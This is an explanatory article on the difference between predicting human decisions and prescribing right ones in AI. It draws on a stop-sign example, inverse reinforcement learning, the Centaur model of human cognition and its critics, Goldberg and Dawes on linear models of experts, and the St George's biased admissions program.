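# Descriptive and prescriptive reasoning in AI: simulating human decisions and prescribing ethical and legal actions

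## What is the difference between describing human decisions and prescribing right ones?

Descriptive reasoning is about what people do or judge, while prescriptive reasoning is about what people or machines ought to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do both. A program that learns from a court's past rulings to forecast the next one is reasoning descriptively, and one that uses a statute's text to derive the ruling it requires is reasoning prescriptively. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text that people wrote, and users then ask them for advice on what to do.

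Describing human decisions and prescribing right ones require different data, methods and tests. A forecast is wrong if people act otherwise, but a rule may still be good even if people break it. A system can do one job well and the other badly, and people can easily mistake a good forecast for good advice.

### One stop sign, three questions

In a hypothetical case, 100 drivers reach a stop sign at an empty crossroads over one night, one at a time. Sixty roll through at walking pace and 40 stop. Another driver is now on her way.

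With no other information, the best estimate is a 60 per cent chance that the driver rolls through. A forecaster who had to give a single answer for each driver would say "rolls" every time and be right about six times in ten. More detail, such as her age, the hour or a police car in the lay-by, might make the forecast more accurate. With or without that detail, the forecast is a descriptive claim, and the way to check it is to watch more drivers.

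If the local traffic code requires a full stop at the line and makes no exception for empty roads, the law requires her to stop. The 60 drivers who rolled through broke this rule, but it still applies to her, and it would apply equally if all 100 had rolled through.

What is right depends on things that neither the count of drivers nor the traffic code contains, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. If a tall hedge hides the side road, she may owe other people a second stop a few metres past the line, where she can see. If she does, all three answers differ, because most drivers roll through, the law requires one stop, and she ought to make two. If the view is clear and her passenger is bleeding badly, perhaps she ought to roll through. The right act would then match what most drivers do, but for reasons unrelated to how many of them do it.

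The answers also change for different reasons. A week of police patrols might cut the number of rollers from 60 to 10, which would change the forecast but not the law or the hedge. The council might replace the stop sign with a give-way sign. That would change the law overnight but not the hedge, and drivers would take months to notice.

Statements about the law can be descriptive or prescriptive. "Stop here" is a prescription, while "The traffic code of this town requires a full stop" describes the town and is true or false in the same way as "60 drivers rolled through". Someone who thinks the rule is foolish can report it without endorsing it. A database with the correct rule for every junction in the country contains only facts, and it guides a driver only if she already accepts that drivers should obey the law. Reports of moral opinion work the same way. The thesis that purely factual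 premises never validly yield a substantive "ought" is called the is-ought gap.

Law and ethics both prescribe actions, but they can conflict. The traffic code forbids the driver with the bleeding passenger from doing what may well be right. In much of the English-speaking world, a passer-by has no general legal duty to help an injured stranger, though most moral outlooks include such a duty.

Machine ethics inherits this conflict. It studies how to make a machine's own behaviour ethically acceptable, whereas computer ethics deals with what people do with computers. An engineer can program a driverless car to stop at every stop sign, so that it obeys the law even in the rare case where a human driver might be right to break it. If she allows exceptions instead, somebody has to state them in advance, for passengers and crossroads that nobody has seen yet. Value alignment is a wider effort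 to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or with sound ethical principles. These are different standards, because the soundness of a principle, unlike the values people hold, is not a fact about people.

### Three vocabularies

Philosophers usually call the prescriptive side "normative". Descriptive ethics is the study of people's moral beliefs, and normative ethics is the study of which principles are correct and how they apply. Psychologists of reasoning make the same distinction. In *From Is to Ought*, Elqayam and Over (2016) separate the question of what human thinking is like from the question of what it ought to be like. Some theorists in that field expect the answers to agree, often because they consider human thinking an adaptation and so likely to be rational. They might count the habits of 60 experienced drivers as some evidence that rolling through makes sense.

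Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, often uses three terms where philosophers use two. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), reserve "normative" for theories of how an idealized, super-intelligent chooser would decide. These theories usually consist of axioms, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Descriptive theories cover how real people choose, including when their preferences violate transitivity. "Prescriptive" work, in this narrower sense, helps real people choose better. Bell and colleagues judge a descriptive model by how well it fits observed choices, a normative model by whether it is an acceptable idealization of rational choice, and a prescriptive model by whether it helps people. They acknowledge that other authors use "normative"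 and "prescriptive" interchangeably, and they adopt their own usage only for that chapter.

An experiment that Bell and colleagues retell shows why they wanted the third term, "prescriptive". Researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 of every 100 patients die during the treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during the treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. Some participants saw these figures as survival rates and others as death rates. Of those who saw survival rates, 37 per cent chose B, compared with 61 per cent of those who saw death rates. Most normative theories imply that the wording should make no difference, since the information is identical, while a descriptive theory has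 to explain why the difference was so large. Neither kind of theory settles how a doctor should present the choice to a patient. Presenting both wordings together did not solve the problem, because the answers were then much closer to those of participants who saw only death rates.

For such a patient, Bell and colleagues suggest imagining an urn of 100 balls, each with two labels, one for her fate under A and one for her fate under B. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls carry the same fate on both, and those balls cannot affect the choice. On the other 22, A means ten deaths during treatment and twelve survivals past five years, while B means one death within the first year and 21 deaths between the first year and the fifth. If the figures are adjusted slightly against A, the question becomes whether she would prefer an even chance of dying in treatment or living past five years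 to certain death between one and five years from now. If she would, she should choose A. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the patient may care about regret, which the urn leaves out, and that an analyst who leads someone step by step to a preference may have created it by "magic mirrors" rather than found it.

*Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) restates the three-way split and makes clear that normative analysis identifies the best course of action given the decision maker's own values. Whether those values are good is outside the analysis, so a burglar with transitive preferences can meet its standard. This "ought" is much narrower than the one in ethics. For questions about machines, the wide sense of "prescriptive" is more useful because it covers both ideal standards and practical advice, and includes law and morality as well as consistency.

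Social psychologists use a third pair of terms, which is the easiest to misread. A descriptive norm is what most people do, while an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. Suppose an interviewer stops all 100 drivers after the crossroads, and 85 of them, including 45 who had just rolled through, call rolling through wrong. The descriptive norm is then to roll through, and the injunctive norm is to stop. "Injunctive" sounds prescriptive, but the figure of 85 is an observation about drivers, just like the figure of 60 who rolled through. A machine that learned the injunctive norm perfectly would still be a descriptive system, because it would only predict what drivers disapprove of.

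### The same split inside AI

AI research has had both aims from early on. Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think. He dismissed as absurd the idea of settling this by a survey of how people use the words, and replaced the question with a game. An interrogator questions a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to say which is which. A machine then takes over one of the parts, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The test still measures a machine against people. If the interrogator asks whether a player stops at stop signs on empty roads at three in the morning, the convincing answer is the one an ordinary driver would give, which may be an admission that they don't always stop.

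Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success by how closely a system matches human performance or by an ideal standard called rationality. Rationality roughly means doing the "right thing" given what the system knows. The human-centred approach has to be partly an empirical science, because someone must find out how people think and act. In the rational approach, the designer must define what counts as doing well, so "rational" in AI does not mean "ethical" or "lawful". A delivery robot that maximizes parcels per hour is rational by this standard when it cuts across a playground, unless its measure of success also includes children's safety.

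Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that describing and prescribing are closer than they look, because the norms used for machines in AI rest on a description of humans. Designers take human reasoning as their benchmark because they want machines that people can understand and work with, and because humans are the only commonly acknowledged example of rational agents. But people regularly fall short of the norms of good reasoning. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, many people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which no theory of probability allows. A machine that fully met the norms would therefore not reason as people do, and Besold and Uckelman expect that it would almost certainly fail Turing's test.

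Besold and Uckelman limit their argument to designers who want human-like machines, excluding pocket calculators and mathematical projects that aim at perfect reasoning. Even for those designers, the argument seems too strong. It rests partly on the unease that people are supposed to feel at almost-human machines, but Besold and Uckelman describe the evidence for that effect as inconsistent. It also rests on comprehensibility, which doesn't require machines to copy human error. A car that halts at every stop sign is easy to understand, even though it behaves differently from most of the drivers in the example.

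A single model can also be intended both to describe human decisions and to improve them. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Thinking* (Kowalski, 2011) presents such a model, based on computational logic, the use of formal logic as a working program. The logic is part of an agent cycle, a loop in which the agent observes, thinks, decides and acts. In a model of this type, quick intuitive processes propose a judgement and slower deliberate ones check it. For example, the driver sees an empty road and keeps her foot off the brake, then recalls the rule or works out what the hedge might conceal. As a description, this is a hypothesis about how drivers think. Kowalski also recommends the methods to people who want to think better, with no computer involved. This recommendation needs separate evidence. Experiments on how people reason bear on the hypothesis, but only a comparison of people who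 use the methods with people who do not would show whether the advice is any good. The methods could therefore be worth teaching even if the model is wrong about human psychology.

### A formal version

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate the moral reasoning of language models, turn the distinction into two exact tasks. What they call the value problem is to predict

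P(j | q, π),

the probability of each judgement j on a moral question q in a population π. Let q be "Was it wrong to roll through the empty sign?" and let π be the 100 drivers whom the interviewer stopped. The correct output is 0.85 for "wrong" and 0.15 for "not wrong".

The norm problem is to answer a question q under a normative theory T by giving a judgement j and a justification r. The justification must derive j by valid steps from T's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. Under a simple utilitarian theory, for example, an act is wrong only if some alternative would have left people better off overall. The relevant features here are that the view was clear, nobody was near, and the driver saved a few seconds. Stopping would have taken a few seconds longer and prevented no harm, so rolling through was not wrong.

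Success at one task does not imply success at the other, and the crossroads example shows this in both directions. A printed table of the interview results solves the value problem for this question perfectly but contains no derivation. The utilitarian derivation is valid but is a poor guide to what the drivers think, since 85 of them disagree with it. A theory on which drivers have a duty to keep traffic rules unless breaking one prevents serious injury would change the verdict to "wrong", in line with the majority. But that theory still gives only one verdict and contains no information about the 15 dissenters.

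Knowing what people care about is also not enough to determine what they should do. Kierans and colleagues use concern about harm as an example. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, even if doing so would reduce the total harm. A virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three may score high on a questionnaire about harm but disagree about a particular case. Kierans and colleagues complain that much current testing of language models treats questionnaire scores as a measure of skill in applying principles.

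The norm problem is narrower than the question of what is right. Solving it means working out what follows from T, whether or not T should be accepted, so a flawless derivation from a bad theory counts as a success. Someone must also first identify the relevant features. A derivation that overlooks the hedge may be valid but useless, and Kierans and colleagues find no general method for identifying relevant features in existing work.

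Although the two tasks are independent, scores on them may not differ in practice. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to drive at a pedestrian for fun, and nearly every theory implies the same. A good predictor of opinion and a good reasoner give the same verdict on such questions, so a test that checks only verdicts cannot distinguish them. To do so, a tester must either use questions where popular opinion differs from the theory's verdict or examine how the answers were derived.

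## How does a machine learn to reproduce human decisions?

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to copy people's choices from records of them. Each record describes a situation (the hour, the weather, whether a police car was in view) and what somebody did in it, such as "rolled" or "stopped". The programmer chooses a policy, a function that takes a situation and returns a probability for each possible action. The policy has adjustable numbers, two or three in a simple model and billions in a language model. Training changes these numbers until the policy gives the recorded choices the highest probability it can.

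In practice, training lowers a score. For each row, the computer works out

−log P(choice made | situation)

under the current policy, and then averages over the table. Researchers call this average the negative log-likelihood. It is zero if the policy gave probability 1 to every choice, and it climbs steeply when the policy was confident and wrong.

Of the 100 drivers at the empty crossroads, 60 rolled through. A policy that has no information about the situation contains a single number, the probability of rolling. If that number is 0.5, the score is 0.693. At 0.6 the score falls to its minimum of 0.673, and at 0.9 it rises to 0.984. If 20 of the drivers saw a police car and only two of them rolled, compared with 58 of the other 80, a policy can use this fact to lower the score to 0.536. It assigns a probability of 0.1 when a police car is in view and 0.725 otherwise. The last step is to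 test the policy on people who were not in the table, because a large enough policy can memorize the table without learning anything that applies to other people.

This procedure doesn't distinguish mistakes from good choices, so if drivers misjudge gaps in traffic at dusk, the clone will too. That is a defect in a program meant to make decisions, but it is useful for other purposes. A road engineer comparing two junction designs needs simulated drivers who brake late, because flawless drivers would hardly ever collide at either junction. A learner in a driving simulator should meet cars that roll through stop signs, since she will meet them on the road. Psychologists need errors because they can only distinguish between theories of reasoning by using problems that some people get wrong, such as the Linda problem.

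Emergency planners also need to simulate how people actually behave, because an evacuation plan that works only if everyone walks calmly to the nearest exit would look fine in a simulation of ideal people. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulated graduation ceremony in a stadium, where a language model generates the responses of about 13,000 attendees. Of the 2,928 students, 2,000 bring family or friends, 800 come in groups with other students and 128 come alone. Some attendees have accessibility needs that change how they move.

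### Inferring what people want

A clone is less useful when a machine has to do better than the people it learned from or act in situations the table does not cover. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover people's goals by searching for a reward function, which scores what happens, that would make sense of their behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. A system that had worked out how much drivers care about saving time and avoiding collisions could apply this to a roundabout none of them had used.

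The first methods looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. People are not that consistent, so most later work assumes noisy rationality: a person usually picks the better option, and slips more often when the options are close. The usual formula makes the probability of an action a proportional to exp(β × V(a)), where V(a) is the value of the action to the person and β sets how reliably she picks the better one. To turn this into a probability, divide by the sum over all the available actions:

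P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b)).

Suppose a driver values rolling through at 2 and stopping at 1. If β is 0.5, the two exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, so she rolls through with probability 2.72 / 4.37, or 62 per cent. If β is 3, the exponentials are 403 and 20, and she rolls through 95 per cent of the time. If β is 0, the values have no effect and she rolls through half the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer people's values from their choices. If drivers roll 60 per cent of the time and β is 1, rolling must be worth 0.41 more to them than stopping, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. If β is 0.1, the gap must be 4.1. The data determine only the product of β and the gap. This does little harm by itself, because multiplying all of someone's values by the same positive number does not change which option she prefers. A negative β is a bigger problem because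 it reverses the inferred preference. With β = −1 and a gap of −0.41, the formula still gives 60 per cent, but now the driver prefers stopping and tends to do the thing she likes less. This is implausible for a real driver, but the counts cannot rule it out.

Noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. If a driver forgets the same hidden side road every night, a program that assumes random mistakes will infer that the driver does not mind a collision there.

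### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. They consider the easiest case for the observer, in which it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

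Even then, every reward function fits, because for any set of wants there is some planner that turns them into the observed behaviour. The driver might want nothing at all and have a planner that makes her roll anyway. She might want only to do whatever she does at each moment, and plan perfectly. The sensible account is that she wants to get home safely and sometimes misjudges a gap. Reversing both her wants and her planner gives an account that fits the same behaviour, in which she wants to crash but usually chooses actions that defeat that goal, so she nearly always gets home.

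A machine that picked the wrong pair could do serious harm. Its regret is how much less it achieves for the person than the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if no reward function is ruled out, then whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, would not pick out the sensible pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The absurd pairs have short programs, since each needs little more than a record of the behaviour itself. The crash-seeking driver needs only a couple more minus signs than the sensible one. They argue that the sensible pair is much longer because it has to specify every bias in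 detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone.

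The claim about length is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. If brains produce behaviour from something like wants and biases, a description of someone's wants and biases could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. Any history of the universe fits a "law" that starts from an empty void and lists every event, yet most physicists would not give up on using simplicity to choose between laws.

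However, this reply does not help with the minus signs, because the sensible pair and its negative are almost equally simple. Choosing between them requires a small assumption beyond simplicity. Brains also may not divide neatly into one part that holds preferences and another that makes errors. If they have a dozen interacting parts, someone must decide which of them a machine should serve and which it should correct.

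Other replies accept that assumptions are needed and look for good ones. One proposal treats biases as a sensible use of limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to carry out and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. More modest methods estimate preferences together with a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, or start from noisy rationality and adjust it to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome such work and acknowledge that existing methods do well on many well-specified problems. They also point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Their result implies that people must therefore share assumptions they did not get from observation. It does not rule out a machine that infers preferences well, provided somebody supplies the right assumptions.

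### Centaur

Forecasting people's choices does not require separating their wants from their errors. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) cloned human choices from 160 psychology experiments, which they rewrote as plain text. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice earns. To build their model, Centaur, Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. They scored only the words that recorded a human choice, so training did not reward the model for predicting the instructions. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

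Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. Roughly speaking, Centaur assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialized models. It predicted choices better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

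Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data, Psych-101. In a game with three slot machines, it scored 0.42, against 0.98 for a specialized model (lower is better). On logic questions it scored 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama, and The New York Times (2025) reported that it tended to fail the questions that people also found hard. In another test, participants watched a series of games and predicted the players' moves. They did well when the players were human and badly when a formula generated the moves. Centaur showed the same weakness, with 64 per cent accuracy for human players and 35 per cent for artificial ones.

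Much of the criticism since then concerns what these scores measure. Centaur is scored on predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Suppose someone picks the left slot machine 55 times and then the right one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is correct on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

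Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested for this by feeding Centaur its own choices instead of a person's. In one task, the left of two machines paid out 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when fed its own choices it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated learner, so the result is weaker evidence about people. In a second task, which used human data, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. On a card-sorting test outside its training, it made far more errors than people do.

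Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the same exploration task alone. They reported that it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be true because they rest on different statistics, and similar averages can hide different patterns from one round to the next.

Critics have also asked whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task description. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) used the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction always to answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would no longer have matched human choices. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding kept only the sequence of past choices, it still beat those models on two. Centaur did better with the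 original text, however, so the rest of the text did affect its predictions.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined which parts of the text matter. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and, across 27 experiments, replaced the details of what participants saw and won with generic wording. This removed 75.7 per cent of the information the models had learned, and their predictions fell below chance, so a pattern in past choices cannot be the whole explanation for models of this kind. Size mattered little for new participants in familiar experiments, where models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it. In unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better, but only three of the 14 beat an ordinary language model with no training on human choices.

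Critics also object that Centaur would explain little even if it predicted perfectly. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by cognitive scientists, describes Psych-101 as a valuable resource but argues that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

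A model can help researchers explain human decisions even when its own workings are unexplained. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), who include some of Centaur's builders and one of its critics, used Centaur in place of volunteers. Their system starts with two theories of how people choose between products. A language model designs experiments on which the theories disagree, Centaur supplies the answers, and the language model rewrites whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The mean squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two starting theories, which came from textbooks. Theories that the same system had developed with human volunteers reached 0.018, but they were tested on the same experiments used to develop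 them.

Jagadish and colleagues think this worked because choosing between two theories doesn't require a simulator to reproduce behaviour exactly. Centaur's choices only have to tend in the same direction as people's where the theories differ. The task also suited Centaur because it resembled the training data and each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur's difficulty with long sequences didn't matter.

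### Simulated individuals

Centaur imitates participants in general, while other researchers want to imitate particular people. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues suggested that a program built on a language model could stand in for one user, learning when she wakes and when she wants her first coffee, so that designers could try out products on it. In 2024, Park and colleagues tried to imitate about 1,000 real people. They interviewed each person at length, gave the transcript to a language model, and had the model answer surveys and take part in experiments as that person.

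People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues judged each simulation against the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers when she retakes a survey, and her simulation matches 60 per cent of them, the simulation scores 60/80, or 0.75. This is a fair way to allow for noise, but a score of 1 would mean only that the simulation predicts her answers as well as her own earlier answers do, not that it matches every answer. The score also covers only what she says in surveys and experiments, which may differ from what she does elsewhere, such as at a stop sign late at night.

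Some researchers would like to simulate people from only a brief description. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task, and names Centaur as a model that might supply such data. But Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 neglects information about individual differences, so a convincing answer from such a profile could owe more to text about people with these traits in Llama's training data than to their actual behaviour. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against this kind of stereotyping, which it calls "essentializing identities", and against accepting a model's output as evidence about humans. The practical safeguard is to compare the simulation with new data from the people it is supposed to represent. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses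 as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests simulations against established findings about human behaviour, which is more demanding than asking whether an answer sounds plausible.

### What would a perfect score show?

Even a perfect forecaster could not bring the score down to zero, because people in the same situation do not all act alike. Psychologists call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. Oh and Gobet think that estimating this ceiling is the best use for models like Centaur, at least for experiments like those in the training data. If a theory of human choice scores much worse than the model, the theory does not capture some pattern in the choices.

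A model that gave exactly the right probability for every choice, after every possible history, would also behave like people when playing alone, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Centaur's failures in solo play therefore show that some of its predicted probabilities are wrong, even though its average score is good. Small errors matter more in solo play because each odd choice becomes part of the history used to predict the next choice.

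A model that predicts human decisions perfectly might still work nothing like a human mind. Namazova and colleagues compare the ideal simulator to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A perfect score would also apply only to the population and conditions tested.

Even a perfect score would not show what the drivers want. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would score perfectly, because it knows what the person would do in every situation, but it still cannot tell her goals from her mistakes without a further assumption.

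## What happens when a copy of human judgement is used to decide?

Behavioural cloning predicts what a person would choose, and an organization can act on the prediction instead of asking the person. A hospital could replace a diagnostician with a model of her past diagnoses, and a college could do the same with its admissions panel. Whether this improves decisions depends on how the model's decisions differ from the person's. Psychologists found more than fifty years ago that the model's decisions are sometimes better.

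### Models that beat the experts they copied

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a firm diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

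For each psychologist, Goldberg then built a model that multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. He chose the 11 weights that brought this sum as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.31 for the typical model. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models still did better 72 per cent of the time.

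The reason is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may give a profile a different rating from the one she gave it last week, whereas a weighted sum always gives the same answer. But the sum also loses something, because a psychologist may notice telling combinations of scores that no simple sum can express. Goldberg weighed the loss against the gain with an equation for r, the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses:

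r = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²).

Here E is how closely the best possible weighted sum tracks the diagnoses, and S is how closely a weighted sum tracks the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the sums leave unexplained, so it captures any skill with combinations. The averages were 0.46 for E, 0.77 for S, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C.

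The model's correlation with the diagnoses is G × E, or 0.313. The first term of the psychologist's correlation is 77 per cent of that, a loss of 0.072. The second term, her skill with combinations, adds back 0.045. The model's correlation is therefore 0.027 higher than hers, a real but small advantage.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gathers five comparisons of this kind, including Goldberg's. In two of them, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten measures such as test scores. Another compared the judgments of the admissions committee in Dawes's department at the University of Oregon with the faculty's later ratings of the students it had admitted. In the last, people estimated the values of ellipses, which experimenters had set using a hidden formula. The table gives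 average correlations with the right answer.

| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
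| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the people in every row. The two columns on the right show models whose weights were not copied from the experts. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan decided only whether each factor should count for or against, and chose how much it counted at random. On average these models did about as well as the copies of the experts, and weighting every factor equally did better still. So the copies succeeded because they added the factors up the same way every time, not because they captured the experts' sense of how much each factor matters. Sums with quite different weights also tend to rank cases similarly. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated. On Dawes's account, the experts contribute their knowledge of which factors to look at and whether each one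 counts for or against.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers judged 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers 72 per cent. Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, and found that 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than the officers they copied. Simply comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was more accurate than either the officers or the models, at 80 per cent.

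Dawes concluded that choosing a less accurate method is unethical because it cheats the people it is applied to. He had overheard a rejected applicant complain that a university had turned her down on mere numbers, without an interview. He replied that a grade average sums up years of work, and that nobody had shown a half-hour interview to be more accurate. This is a serious argument for using formulas, but it assumes that the numbers and the measure of success used to test their accuracy are fair.

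### Random inconsistency and shared bias

An invented example shows which of an examiner's errors a copy of his judgement removes and which it keeps. Eight learners take a driving test on the same day, four before lunch and four after, and all of them drive well enough to deserve 7 out of 10. In each session, two learners are over 60 and two are younger. The examiner marks everyone one point too high before lunch and one point too low after it. He also takes two points off anyone over 60 in both sessions.

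The examiner gives younger learners 8 in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and older learners 6 and 4. A model given each learner's age but not the time of the test will predict the average for each age group, which is 7 for younger learners and 5 for older ones. The model's marks are wrong by 1 point on average, compared with 1.5 for the examiner's. The model is more accurate because it removes the effect of the time of day, but it keeps the whole deduction for age.

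Suppose the pass mark is 6. The examiner passed all four younger learners and two of the four older ones, while the model passes only the four younger ones. The two older learners had passed because the examiner was inconsistent, and they fail under the more accurate copy.

Using more examiners does not remove a bias they all share. Averaging the marks of a hundred examiners mostly cancels out their different moods, along with many of their personal quirks. That is why Goldberg gained nothing by modelling the average judgement of all 29 psychologists. The average already had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the model of it had 0.33. But if all hundred examiners deduct two points for age, the average mark is also two points lower. In a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warn that a simulation will repeat any misconception its judges share.

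Accuracy figures can also hide a shared bias. In the driving example, the right mark is assumed to be 7, but at Oregon, accuracy was measured against the faculty's later opinion of the students. If the faculty underrated some group of students, a formula that underrated the same group would look more accurate as a result.

### An admissions program that matched its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first round of selection. He hoped to save work and to remove inconsistencies between selectors, the benefit Goldberg had measured. After studying how the staff chose candidates, he adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to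 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

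In December 1986, two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that Franglen responded to him, "It used to be worse". In a February 1988 report, the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*, the school accepted that the allegations were proven, revised its admissions procedures and offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down.

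The program was an excellent description of the panel. Franglen had checked it against the panel's grades, so it would have scored worse if it had treated applicants fairly. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already there. Going back to the human panel would therefore not have helped. The school was not unusually hostile to minorities by the standards of the time. Among its students, 12 per cent had names that did not sound European, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. This worried Lowry and Macpherson more than it reassured them, because it raised the question of what other schools were doing.

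It is unclear whether the program treated women and minorities worse than the panel had. A correlation of 90 to 95 per cent is consistent with either answer. The driving example shows how a copy could do more harm than the people it copies, by always applying a deduction that they applied only on some days. But a program's deductions, unlike a panel's, are written down where a colleague can read them. This advantage was largely wasted at St George's, because many of the staff did not know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias.

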